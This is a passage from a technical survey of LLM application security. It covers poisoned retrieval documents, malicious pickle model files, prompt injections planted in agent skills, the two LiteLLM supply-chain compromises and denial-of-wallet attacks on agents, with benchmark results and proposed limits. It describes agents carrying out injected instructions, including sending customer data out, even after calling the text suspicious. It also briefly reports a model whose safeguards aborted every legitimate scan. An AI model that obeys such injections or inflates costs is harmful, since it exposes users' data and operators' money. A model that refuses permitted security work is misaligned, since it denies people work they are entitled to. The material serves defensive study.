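Detectors that catch known attacks can miss newer ones. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that detectors caught 67% to 94% of the documents from an older attack but only 8.7% to 34.2% of those from the paper's new attack. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), the first layer of a three-layer defence missed all 500 documents that the researchers had adapted to avoid it.

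Controlling who can add documents depends less on recognising an attack. Natanzi and Tang recommend lists of approved sources, labels recording each document's origin, and checks for outdated material. The shop could keep customers' tickets apart from its policies and require a named employee to approve every policy change. If a poisoned document still gets in, the shop can delete it, whereas removing poison from a trained model may require retraining. The refund tool should take the returns period from the shop's own database, so that a false policy in a document might mislead a customer but could not release a payment.

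## Supply-chain scanning: model files, agent skills and the LiteLLM compromise

A poisoned model can do harm only through what it writes and the tools it calls. Most other parts of an LLM application contain ordinary code, so if an attacker tampers with one of them, the attacker's code runs on the company's computers without involving the model. Guardrails don't read that code, and a policy engine that checks an agent's tool calls doesn't cover it. The company has to find the tampering before it installs the part, or limit the damage afterwards.

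### Packages, model files, tool servers and skills

The online shop's agent uses four kinds of component that other people made. Packages are bundles of code that developers download from public indexes, and each one can bring in dozens more. Model files contain trained models. The shop rents its main model, but it has a model file if it runs a detector such as Prompt Guard 2 on its own computers. Tool servers connect the agent to other services through MCP. Agent skills are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent a new task such as filling in a customs form.

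| Component | When its code or text takes effect | What a scan before use can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Package | On installation, or when a program starts | A malicious update released after the scan |
| Model file | When the application loads it | A backdoor in the model's parameters |
| Tool server | When the agent reads its tool descriptions or outputs | Changes that its operator makes later |
| Agent skill | When a request matches the skill | Content that the skill fetches from elsewhere later |

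Tool servers are the hardest to inspect because an outside company may run them. The shop can read a server's tool descriptions but not its code, and the operator can change both after the shop has approved the server. A hostile server can also run up the agent's bill.

### Model files that run code

Many models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and *PickleBall* (2025) found that it is common among the most popular models on Hugging Face, a large public library of models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object as well as numbers. When an application loads the file, Python follows the instructions in order:

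1. Find the function with this name in one of the installed packages.
2. Read these values from the file.
3. Call the function with the values.
4. Add the result to the object and continue.

In a harmless file, the function might arrange the values into a grid of numbers. But the format doesn't restrict which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that starts another program. The attacker's code then runs with all the application's permissions as soon as the application loads the file, before the model has answered anything.

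A scanner can read these instructions without executing them. Some scanners have a list of forbidden operations and flag any file that uses one. They rarely flag harmless models, but they miss every dangerous function that isn't on the list, and each package installed on the computer adds more functions that an attacker could use. Other scanners have a list of permitted operations and reject everything else. They are much harder to evade, but they also reject harmless models that need an unusual function. Policy engines such as Progent involve the same choice.

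According to *PickleBall*, existing defences are insecure or don't work with a substantial share of popular pickle models. Its own defence analyses each software library's source code to make a separate list of the operations that library's models need, and allows only those when a file loads. In tests, this stopped every known attack in a set of malicious models, and most harmless models still loaded.

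That is a better combination than either kind of list usually achieves, though the attacks were a fixed set and nobody had adapted them to the new defence. The harmless models that failed to load are also a security problem, because many developers who need one will switch the protection off rather than give up the model.

A file in the newer safetensors format contains only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading it runs no code from the file. The shop should prefer such files when a model's publisher offers them. If only a pickle file exists, the shop can convert it once on an isolated computer that holds no passwords. A safe format doesn't protect against scripts that come with the model, and the numbers can still contain a backdoor.

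### Flagging a skill and finding the injection

Skills are harder to scan than model files because the dangerous part may be an ordinary English sentence. When an agent loads a skill, it follows the skill's instructions with all of its own permissions. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) compares its own skill scanner with those of Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent.

They measured the share of tampered skills that a scanner flags for any reason and the share in which it identifies the injected text. Suppose an attacker adds a line to the shop's customs-form skill that sends customers' addresses to a stranger, and a scanner reports only that the skill doesn't declare which tools it uses. That counts as a success on the first measure, but the shop then declares the tools and installs the skill with the injection still in it.

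SkillSecurer gives the whole skill to a language model and asks it to quote the exact passage behind each problem. A program discards any finding whose quotation does not appear in the skill. SkillSecurer then asks the model for a corrected version of the skill in a second request.

The researchers used two sets of tampered skills with a record of what had changed. For the first, another language model added nine kinds of injection to each of 20 skills, making 180 tampered versions. The second was 165 skills from Skill-Inject, a separate public collection. SkillSecurer was credited with finding an injection if one of its quotations closely matched the injected text, or if a second model judged that a finding was about the injection. For the other scanners, GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the findings into confirmed, plausible and wrong matches, so their results are given as a range wherever some matches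 were only plausible.

Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners can run with or without a language model. Every scanner that used one used Claude Sonnet 5.

| Scanner | Generated set: flagged | Generated set: injection identified | Skill-Inject: flagged | Skill-Inject: injection identified | Model cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSecurer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7–9 cents |
| NVIDIA | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 13–14 cents |
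| Cisco | 95.6% | 93.9% | 100% | 79% | 5–7 cents |
| Tencent | 96.7% | 54–94% | 95.8% | 47–86% | 14–17 cents |
| NVIDIA, no language model | 40.6% | 25–26% | 80.0% | 30–32% | None |
| Cisco, no language model | 7.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | None |

Cisco's scanner flagged every tampered skill in Skill-Inject, but in about one in five it flagged only something other than the injection. Tencent's reports were often too general to tell whether they referred to the injection. Scanning by fixed rules alone hardly worked. Without a language model, Cisco's scanner detected only one skill in Skill-Inject, which contained a well-known attack phrase word for word.

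SkillSecurer's lead over NVIDIA's scanner is too small to matter. NVIDIA's scanner missed 3 of 345 injections, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers also picked Claude Sonnet 5 because it had worked best with SkillSecurer on Skill-Inject, then used Skill-Inject again for the comparison. SkillSecurer's shorter reports are a more useful advantage. It produced 198 findings on the 180 generated skills, while NVIDIA's scanner produced 757 and often reported the same passage under several headings.

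SkillSecurer's performance also depends on the model it uses. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, it identified 91.7% of the injections in the generated set and 97.0% of those in Skill-Inject. Claude Fable 5 was unusable because its cybersecurity safeguards aborted every scan. Nobody adapted the injections to evade a scanner, so these rates are upper bounds.

### False alarms on ordinary skills

Mecca and colleagues also ran SkillSecurer on 130 skills that were probably harmless. It reported 87 findings in 45 of them (34.6%). Three reviewers examined each finding, and a majority confirmed 74 as real weaknesses, such as a skill that asked for more access than it needed. None looked like a deliberate attack.

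The false-positive rate therefore depends on what the shop wants to detect. For security weaknesses, 13 of the 87 findings (15%) were mistaken, while for planted attacks, all 45 flags were false alarms. The paper compares its results favourably with earlier false-positive rates of 42.4% for NVIDIA's scanner and 84.0% for Cisco's. Those rates are shares of harmless skills flagged, so the comparable figure is 34.6%, not 15%. That is a modest improvement on NVIDIA's rate, though the sets of skills were not identical.

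The same problem appears in public catalogues. The researchers scanned 954 popular skills from the site skills.sh, which already publishes verdicts from three other scanners. Those three together flagged 378 of the skills, while SkillSecurer flagged 168, including 64 that none of the others had. One of the three, from the security company Snyk, flagged 326 skills, 169 of them only because they read material from outside, which many skills are designed to do.

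Deliberate attacks seem to be rare. Mecca and colleagues cite a study that collected 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 1 in 630. At that rate, 10,000 skills would contain about 16 malicious ones. If a scanner caught all 16 and flagged 17.6% of the collection, the same share that SkillSecurer flagged on skills.sh, a reviewer would have to read 1,760 skills, of which about 1 in 110 would be malicious. Scanning all 10,000 would cost less than $1,000, so nearly all of the expense would be the reviewer's time. A company that installs five skills can easily read five reports, but the operator of a catalogue with thousands of skills needs a scanner that flags far fewer harmless ones.

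Some of the weaknesses are dangerous even though nobody planted them. The researchers chose five flagged skills, put attacks in the tickets, web pages and other outside material that the skills process, and ran each skill with six models. The attack worked in 13 of the 30 combinations of skill and model. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted all five attacks, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each failed on four. Models sometimes described the attack text as suspicious but carried out the attack anyway.

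After SkillSecurer's corrections, the attack still worked in 3 of the 30 combinations. In two of those, the correction was a warning in the skill's troubleshooting section, which the agent never reached. A policy engine would enforce a rule whether or not the agent had read it.

### How malicious versions of LiteLLM reached the public

LiteLLM is a free package that lets an application call models from many providers through one interface. Companies often give it the access keys for all of those providers, so it is a valuable target. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts its installations at 15 to 20 million a week. (PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the main public source of Python packages.)

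The attack began with Trivy, a widely used security tool that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's developers ran it automatically whenever they built a new version. According to BoostSecurity (2026), a group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy on March 19, 2026. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's build always fetched the newest Trivy, without fixing the version or verifying a checksum.

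*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes two further mistakes. Every step of the build ran in one shared environment, which contained long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The malicious Trivy could therefore copy the passwords during a routine security scan. Trend Micro, citing the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the compromised Trivy still ran its scan and printed normal results, so the developers had no visible reason for suspicion.

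On March 24 the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's usual release process. The code searched each computer for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers. It also tried to install itself permanently and to spread to other machines. The second version ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

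### A frozen laptop raised the alarm

The first report came from an engineer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, whose laptop had frozen. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malware contained a bug. Each Python process the malware started triggered it again, until about 11,000 processes had overwhelmed the computer.

The engineer investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The transcript in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) shows that Claude first concluded the processes were not malware and blamed a runaway Claude session. The engineer kept asking, and after about 27 minutes they found the malicious file.

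| Time on March 24 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | The engineer's code editor installs 1.82.8 |
| 11:09 | The engineer forces the frozen laptop to restart |
| 11:40 | The engineer and Claude find the malware |
| 11:58 | The engineer emails PyPI |
| About 13:11 | PyPI blocks downloads |

LiteLLM's developers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes for the first of them. PyPI's figure is almost certainly right, because at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload, the engineer downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI and found the malware in it. PyPI also says it received its first report after 79 minutes, which matches the engineer's email to the minute.

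In that time, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. The number of victims is probably lower, because automated builds often download the same package repeatedly. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

No public account says that a scanner or runtime monitor raised the first alarm. A programming mistake by the attackers exposed the compromise, and a version without it might have stayed available much longer. The attackers got in through Trivy, the only scanner known to have played a part. A security scanner often has access to the same secrets as the code it checks, so it needs the same precautions as any other outside component. The shop should pin the scanner to a fixed version, run it in a separate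 environment and keep publishing passwords away from it.

### A properly signed malicious release

After March, LiteLLM's developers replaced long-lived publishing passwords with PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which gives an approved build process a short-lived credential. They also began signing their container images (ready-to-run copies of the software). According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish a release.

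On October 21 attackers got through anyway. LiteLLM (2026) states that its release process "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0. The developers at first suspected a software flaw. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that their final analysis instead traced the attack to a master key in a configuration file that someone had put in a public place in May. The team noticed and marked its exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

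In October the attackers used the key to get the access rights of the project's owner, and then those of two engineers. Earlier that week the team had relaxed its rule about the office laptop, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attackers started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other.

Detection was much faster this time. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted the malicious package within six minutes of its release. PyPI blocked it about an hour and 40 minutes after the upload, and the package received roughly 49,000 downloads. Some of the container images stayed available for about an hour longer. If the six-minute figure is right, scanning worked well and most of the exposure came from the delay between detection and removal. PyPI can already quarantine a package automatically when enough trusted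 reporters flag it, and wider use of this system could shorten that delay.

### Inventories, signatures and fixed versions

An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists an application's components and their versions. With one, the shop could have checked within minutes whether it had installed a bad version of LiteLLM. An inventory doesn't show that a component is safe, and it helps only if it covers the software that ran. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that a deployment file may specify only the "latest" image, which was malicious for part of October 21 and harmless before that. An inventory should therefore record each image's hash as well as its name.

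A signature shows that somebody with access to the signing key or the release process approved a file, and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't show what the file does. In March the attackers had only the publishing passwords, so if LiteLLM had already been signing its packages and users had been checking, a missing signature could have exposed the malicious packages. In October the attackers controlled the signing process, and the signature was valid.

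In October, the build records named the source of the code as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that the genuine project, "BerriAI/litellm", does not have. A person could easily miss the difference, but a program that compared the recorded source with the expected one would have rejected the release.

Pinning a package's version makes every build use that version instead of the newest. If the build also checks the file's hash, it rejects a file that someone has replaced. Both LiteLLM attacks relied on users who took the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says its official container image was safe in March because it used pinned package versions.

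PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March took the newest version. In October, the security company Socket put weekly downloads at about 23 million, or roughly 2,280 a minute. The malicious version received about 49,000 downloads in 101 minutes, or 485 a minute, which is about 21% of the usual rate. The two percentages come from different counts, so the fall from 40–50% to 21% is only a rough sign that more users had started to pin their versions or delay updates.

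Pinning a dependency's version protects only the installations that use the pin. The FutureSearch engineer's own project had pinned LiteLLM to an older, harmless version. The malicious version arrived when an MCP plug-in in the code editor installed 77 packages. An inventory of the company's product would probably have missed that plug-in, because it was on a developer's laptop.

Old versions also have flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on 1.82.6, which it had checked and found no malware in, or on an earlier version. LiteLLM (2026) later disclosed that every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a weakness in the code that checks access keys. A company that followed the advice and never upgraded from 1.82.6 would still have that weakness.

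PyPI recommends a cooldown, in which a computer does not install any package version released in, for example, the last three days. This would have avoided both attacks, since PyPI blocked each within hours. Urgent security fixes have to bypass the delay, and PyPI notes that two common update tools already let them through.

A cooldown also relies on someone else finding the malware first. In March, a user who had installed the new version within minutes of its release found it. If everyone had waited three days, the malware might have gone unnoticed for that long. The October case suggests that this risk is shrinking, because security companies now inspect new packages as they appear.

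| Check | What it establishes | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which versions are in use | Finds affected computers afterwards | Finds affected computers afterwards |
| Signature | Who approved the file, and that it is unchanged | Missing, though LiteLLM was not yet signing | Valid |
| Fixed version with a hash | The file is the one chosen earlier | Avoids the malware | Avoids the malware |
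| Three-day cooldown | The release has been public for three days | Avoids the malware | Avoids the malware |
| Comparison with public source code | The package matches the code that people can review | Shows a mismatch | Shows a mismatch |

Comparing a package with its public source code, the check in the last row, is less common than the other checks but would have detected both compromises. In March LiteLLM's public code had no release matching either malicious version, and in October the public code for 1.107.0 did not contain the malware, so reviewing the public code alone would have found nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) treats such mismatches as a warning sign, and LiteLLM compared 20 earlier packages with their source code after the March attack. The comparison is harder for packages that contain compiled code, because the same source can produce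 slightly different files. It would also miss malware that an attacker added to the public code.

### Limiting the damage after installation

If malware gets past all these checks, the shop can still limit what it steals. In March the malware sent the stolen data to a web address that LiteLLM did not own, so a network rule allowing connections only to approved addresses would have blocked the transfer. The shop can also give each program only the keys it needs.

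Stolen keys still work after the malware is removed, so the shop has to replace every key that was on an affected computer. The October attack shows what can happen if it overlooks one. The Vanguard USA reports that within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use at the victims' expense. A spending limit on each key would cap that loss even before anyone noticed the theft.

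## DoW-Bench: measuring and stopping denial-of-wallet attacks on agents

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the shop's own software spends the shop's money, so the attacker doesn't need a stolen key to spend it directly.

### From serverless functions to agents

*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) was the first academic analysis of the attack. It studied serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a company's code on demand and charges for each run. When a flood of requests that could crash an ordinary web server hits a serverless application, the provider adds machines to keep it working, and the company pays for every fake request. Others had called this a "financial exhaustion attack" or "denial of capital", and *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) cites a 2008 blog post on "economic denial of sustainability" in cloud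 computing.

Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded denial-of-wallet attack, so they calculated what one would cost. If 1,000 hijacked computers each sent 2,000 requests an hour to a function that shrinks photos, the owner would pay about $40,000 a month. Each computer would send roughly one request every two seconds, slowly enough to pass for ordinary traffic. They also noted that the obvious defence, a limit on requests or running time, protects the budget by refusing service, so the attacker can still keep real customers out.

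In serverless computing, the attacker has to send every request that the victim pays for. An agent makes most of its model calls itself, so an attacker who controls one of its tools can influence how many calls the agent makes and how much text each contains.

### Paying again for earlier tool outputs

A model has no memory between calls, so the host (the program that runs the agent) sends the whole conversation each time, including every earlier tool output. In OpenAI's agent software, for example, the host calls the model, runs the requested tools, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. A provider can store the conversation instead, but the customer still pays for the earlier tokens, all of which OpenAI bills as input on every new call.

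Suppose the starting input has *P* tokens and each tool output has *T*. Ignoring the model's own replies, the first call contains *P* tokens, the second *P* + *T*, and the *n*th *P* + (*n* − 1)*T*. The total input for *N* calls is

*N* × *P* + (*N*(*N* − 1)/2) × *T*.

The second term is the cost of rereading old outputs, and it grows with the square of the number of calls. The table uses *P* = 500 and *T* = 1,000, with prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic's *Claude Platform*. Input tokens cost $2 per million. With caching, the provider briefly saves the results of processing earlier text, and charges $2.50 per million tokens to store them and $0.10 per million to reuse them.

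| Calls | Input on the last call | Total input | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,500 | 50,000 | $0.10 | $0.03 |
| 20 | 19,500 | 200,000 | $0.40 | $0.07 |
| 40 | 39,500 | 800,000 | $1.60 | $0.17 |
| 1,000 | 999,500 | 500 million | $1,000 | $52 |

Doubling the calls from 20 to 40 quadruples the total input. Caching cuts the 40-call bill by almost 90%, but only if each call comes within about five minutes of the previous one. The final row is close to the model's maximum input of one million tokens, so a separate spending limit is still needed.

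The formula also applies to an agent doing a long, legitimate job. A malicious tool can raise the bill by returning longer outputs, which increases *T*, or by keeping the agent running, which increases *N*.

### What DoW-Bench measured

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a test environment called DoW-Bench to measure denial-of-wallet attacks by a hostile tool. The attacker controls one outside tool that the agent already has permission to use, such as a document search, but has no passwords and no access to the victim's computers. The tool's answers have the correct format and look relevant to the task, so they contain little that a filter for forbidden content would catch.

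The study, published in September 2026, covers 243 runs with six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3, Nemotron and Qwen 3. The researchers tried six types of attack. Some enlarged the model's input, while others made it write more or make more calls. For each session they calculated

*R* = (*p₁* + *p₂* + … + *p_N*) / *p₁*,

where *pᵢ* is the number of input tokens in call *i*. The largest value was 14,293, in a session with Mistral Large.

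They could work out dollar costs for only 78 sessions, because the rest had no listed price.

| | Sessions with a price | Median cost | Highest cost | Sessions above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 |
| Attacked | 69 | $0.715 | $3.40 | 51 |

Results varied widely between models. Under the simplest attack, GPT-4o had a median ratio of 5,778, while Llama 3.3 never exceeded 40 because it always stopped within two turns. Another type of attack usually failed against Llama at once, with a median ratio of 1, but one of the 11 runs reached 2,437, so an owner can't count on the model to stop by itself.

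Most of the extra cost seems to come from additional calls rather than longer outputs. In a separate experiment where every session made exactly four tool calls, the simplest attack cost only 25% to 31% more than a harmless session, and a second type of attack cost no more than a harmless session.

### Why the ratio sounds worse than the bill

No session cost more than $3.40, even with a ratio of 14,293. The ratio can be this high because it compares the whole session with its first input, which can be tiny. In the 40-call example above, the ratio is 800,000 / 500, or 1,600, and the bill is $1.60. If the same agent started with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, the total would rise to 980,000 tokens and the bill to $1.96, but the ratio would fall to 196.

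Harmless sessions also have high ratios. Their median ratio was between 24 and 55 in five of the six model families, and one session reached 209. Comparing costs is more informative. The median attacked session cost about 50 times as much as the median harmless one, although that figure is based on only nine harmless sessions.

Other studies report smaller ratios because they compare different things. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report attacks that multiplied the cost per query by up to 658, measured by the tokens the model wrote, which rose from an average of 87 to 57,255. At Sonnet 5.5's price of $10 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost 57 cents instead of less than a tenth of a cent. The agents, which ran in a simulator, usually still gave the right answer, so a customer might notice only a delay.

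*SkillBloat* (2026) tested agent skills that an attacker had altered. With an altered skill, a coding agent using GPT-5.5 cost $5.41 on one very simple task instead of $0.21. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated customer-service tasks and a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash. Its strongest attack raised average use from 179,400 to 912,800 tokens per task.

| Study | Largest ratio | What it compares |
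|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | All the input in one session, with that session's first input |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Average output per query, with and without the attack |
| *SkillBloat* | 76 | Tokens for one task, with and without the altered skill |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 | Average tokens per task, with and without the attack |

The last figure is the closest to the online shop's situation, because the tasks were long and realistic enough to use many tokens even without an attack. The attack inserted at most one oversized output per task, so the figure could be higher if an attacker inserted more.

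The danger to the shop is a compromised tool that the agent uses in every conversation. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day and an attacker takes over its order-lookup tool. In DoW-Bench, attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average and harmless ones $0.014, so the shop's daily bill would rise from $140 to $8,200, or about $246,000 over 30 days. Ordinary customers would start all the sessions, so the attacker would have no further work to do. An attacker who had to open each conversation personally could do far less damage, since even 100 sessions at $3.40 each would cost the shop only $340.

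### Four limits before each model call

Zhang and colleagues propose that the host check four things before it sends a tool output to the model: the size of the input, its growth since the last call, the number of repeated tool calls and the money spent so far. If any exceeds its limit, the host makes no further calls. They tested three settings.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
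| Input tokens per call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth since the last call, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth as a multiple of the first input | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Tool-calling turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

If *g* is the growth in tokens since the last call, the growth check stops the session when

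*g* > *a*, or when *g*/*p₁* > *r* and *g* > 2,000,

where *a* and *r* are the two growth limits in the table. At the moderate setting, an agent that starts with 500 tokens and receives an output of 3,000 would stop at once, because the growth is six times the first input. An agent that starts with 5,000 tokens could receive the same output and continue. The 1,000-token outputs in the earlier example would never trigger this check. The limit of five tool-calling turns in a row would stop that agent instead.

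The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, and the limits stopped all of them under each of the three settings. At the moderate setting, the growth check almost always acted first. The researchers also replayed one attack of each of the six types with and without the growth check. For five types, the growth check stopped the session after it had cost $0.008 to $0.024. Without that check, the other limits stopped the same sessions at $0.10 to $0.15.

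Stopping all 41 attacks is weak evidence that the limits work well, because the researchers replayed only attacks that had lasted several turns, and any session that goes on long enough will eventually cross a fixed limit, whether or not it is an attack. The amount spent before the stop and the harmless work lost are better measures of these limits.

The recorded attacks could not adapt to the limits, but that matters less here than in tests of detectors, because rewording an injection can hide it from a detector but can't hide the tokens it uses from the provider's billing. DoW-Bench also tests seven sequences designed around the moderate limits. All seven triggered a limit, and the most expensive had cost $0.105 by then, slightly over the $0.10 limit, because the host counts the cost of a call after making it. An attacker who knows the limit can still run up almost $0.10 in charges in every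 session.

In tests on a running agent, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacked sessions before the next model call. The provider rejected the other two because their inputs were too large.

### False alarms on short and long tasks

At the moderate setting, the growth check wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 harmless runs (0.19%), both of which had an unusually small first input. This rate is very low, but the runs averaged only about three turns, and it covers only one of the four limits.

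The limit on repeated calls did far worse on longer work. Zhang and colleagues recorded 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and the moderate setting would have stopped all of them at the sixth turn. If a company adopted all four limits because of the 0.19% figure, its agent might never finish a long task. The researchers then made the limit on consecutive turns depend on how fast the input was growing. The new rule stopped none of the 60 workflows, although the $0.10 budget still stopped seven.

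DoW-Bench also tests a much simpler defense, a single limit of 20,000 tokens on the input. The limit stopped all six types of attack and none of the 1,050 harmless runs, but it acted later than a slightly adjusted growth check. Attacks had reached 26% of their full cost when the limit stopped them, compared with 5% for the growth check. In most DoW-Bench sessions that difference would only be cents, so a simple limit may be enough for a small company.

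### Fixed and progress-based budgets

A fixed budget stops a long, useful job at the same amount as a runaway one. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a budget that grows as the agent makes progress. It starts at $0.10, rises to $0.13 when the agent has reached seven of ten milestones, and to $0.16 at the tenth. The host checks each milestone itself and ignores the agent's claims. For a refund, the shop could use milestones such as finding the order and registering the return.

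The researchers gave Mistral Small 4 the same 24 tasks under each budget, with the other three limits switched off.

| | Fixed budget | Progress-based budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks stopped early by the budget | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The progress-based budget clearly did better, but it also allowed up to 60% more spending. The experiment didn't test a fixed budget of $0.16, with which the agent might have completed just as many tasks. It also included no attacks, which is where a progress-based budget should have an advantage. If a hostile tool prevented progress, the host would stop the session at $0.10 instead of $0.16.

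Caching also affected the comparison. The researchers ran each task under one budget and then the other, and the second run was often cheaper because the provider had already cached some of the input. Under the fixed budget, only 4 of 12 tasks were completed when it went first, but 9 of 12 were completed when it went second. Under the progress-based budget, 11 of 12 were completed in either order.

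The fixed budget failed mainly because it was too close to the normal cost of the work. The shop could avoid this by recording what several thousand ordinary conversations cost and setting its limit at several times the usual amount. Progress-based budgets would be worth the extra effort for long jobs whose costs vary greatly, if the host can check the milestones in the company's own records. They don't suit open-ended questions, which have no obvious milestones.

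### Shortening the history

A host can also reduce the bill by sending less of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on two providers' services: keeping every tool output in full, deleting old ones, and replacing them with short summaries of the facts. The host generated the summaries using fixed rules, without calling a model.

On one set of 12 tasks, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. On another set, in which the agent needed facts from earlier outputs, it completed only 2 of 12 tasks on each service with deletion, but 10 on one and 11 on the other with summaries.

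Summaries are therefore much better than deletion, but fixed rules can produce them only if the developer knows in advance which facts will matter. That is realistic for the shop's order records, which always have the same fields, but harder for web pages.

### A defence tested on newer models

DoW-Bench used older models, including GPT-4o from 2024. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested another defence with Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Their host divides each task into fixed steps and gives each step a one-time token budget, based on what similar harmless tasks used, that retries don't renew. A step counts as finished only when the host confirms the result in the company's records. If the agent runs out of tokens or gets stuck, it can try again using a small shared reserve.

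The table gives the results for Qwen without an attack and at the highest intensity of each of three attacks.

| Attack | Tokens per task, no defence | With the defence | Change in share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| One oversized output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Padding in up to four outputs | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| Four false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

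The defence had little downside when there was no attack, and it prevented most of the damage from oversized outputs. Against repeated padding, it was a poor trade-off. It saved about 62,000 tokens per task (roughly 12 cents at Sonnet 5.5's price without caching), but the share of tasks completed fell from 57% to 43%. If paying staff to finish a failed task costs $5, the extra failures would cost an average of 70 cents per task attempted.

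The agent needed the reserve for retries to complete most of its tasks under attack. Across all attack intensities, it completed 55% to 64% of them with the reserve and only 21% to 31% without it. A defence that merely cuts the agent off therefore creates the problem Kelly and colleagues described, in which the company saves money but stops serving its customers.

### Where the limits belong

Zhang and colleagues also searched 3,830 public repositories of MCP tool servers and related connection software for signs of the four limits. Only 71 (1.9%) had any, and none had all four. A manual check of 60 results supported the program's classifications.

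This number is weak evidence about how many agents have protection. A tool server receives only the calls sent to it and has no data on what the session has cost. A limit in a server's own code also wouldn't stop a hostile server. The researchers argue that the limits belong in the host, and their scan did not cover hosts.

Some hosts already offer such limits. Anthropic's agent software has optional caps on turns and dollars, but if the developer sets neither, the agent runs until the model ends the task. According to Anthropic, the dollar cap counts only the current request's spending and resets when someone clears the conversation, so a company that wants a daily limit has to keep its own total. For sessions on its own platform, Anthropic offers a budget that pauses the work instead of ending it, and the developer can raise or remove the budget to resume it. A survey of how many companies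 turn these settings on would be more informative than the count of repositories.

Nobody outside the DoW-Bench team can repeat its experiments yet, because the researchers withheld the code and data to prevent misuse. This hardly affects the main argument, because anyone can check the formula against a provider's price list. It matters more for the false-alarm rate and the comparison of budgets, which depend on the tasks the researchers chose.

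The shop should start with a spending limit on each conversation, but that alone would not contain the losses from a compromised tool. With a $0.10 limit and 10,000 conversations a day, the loss could still reach about $1,000 a day, and many customers would get no answer. The shop also needs a daily limit for the whole application and an alert when many conversations reach their limits at once. If most of those conversations used the same tool, the shop can disconnect it and let staff handle the requests.

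## Cost-exhaustion faults found by fuzzing, and overruns recorded in use

A spending limit caps the model's bill, but not the memory and disk space an agent uses on the computer that runs it. If the shop's agent saves every photo customers send of their broken kettles and never deletes any, 1,000 photos of 10 megabytes each will fill a 10-gigabyte disk, and the agent will stop working for everyone. An attacker could send that many in an afternoon, and ordinary customers would eventually fill the disk too.

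Developers can look for such faults before release by fuzzing, which means sending a program many varied inputs until one makes it fail. A traditional fuzzer changes characters or bits at random, which works badly on an agent because a garbled request rarely leads the model to use the tool that contains the fault. AgentDoS, which Luo, Dai and colleagues describe in *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026), instead uses a language model to write sensible requests.

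### How AgentDoS chooses its requests

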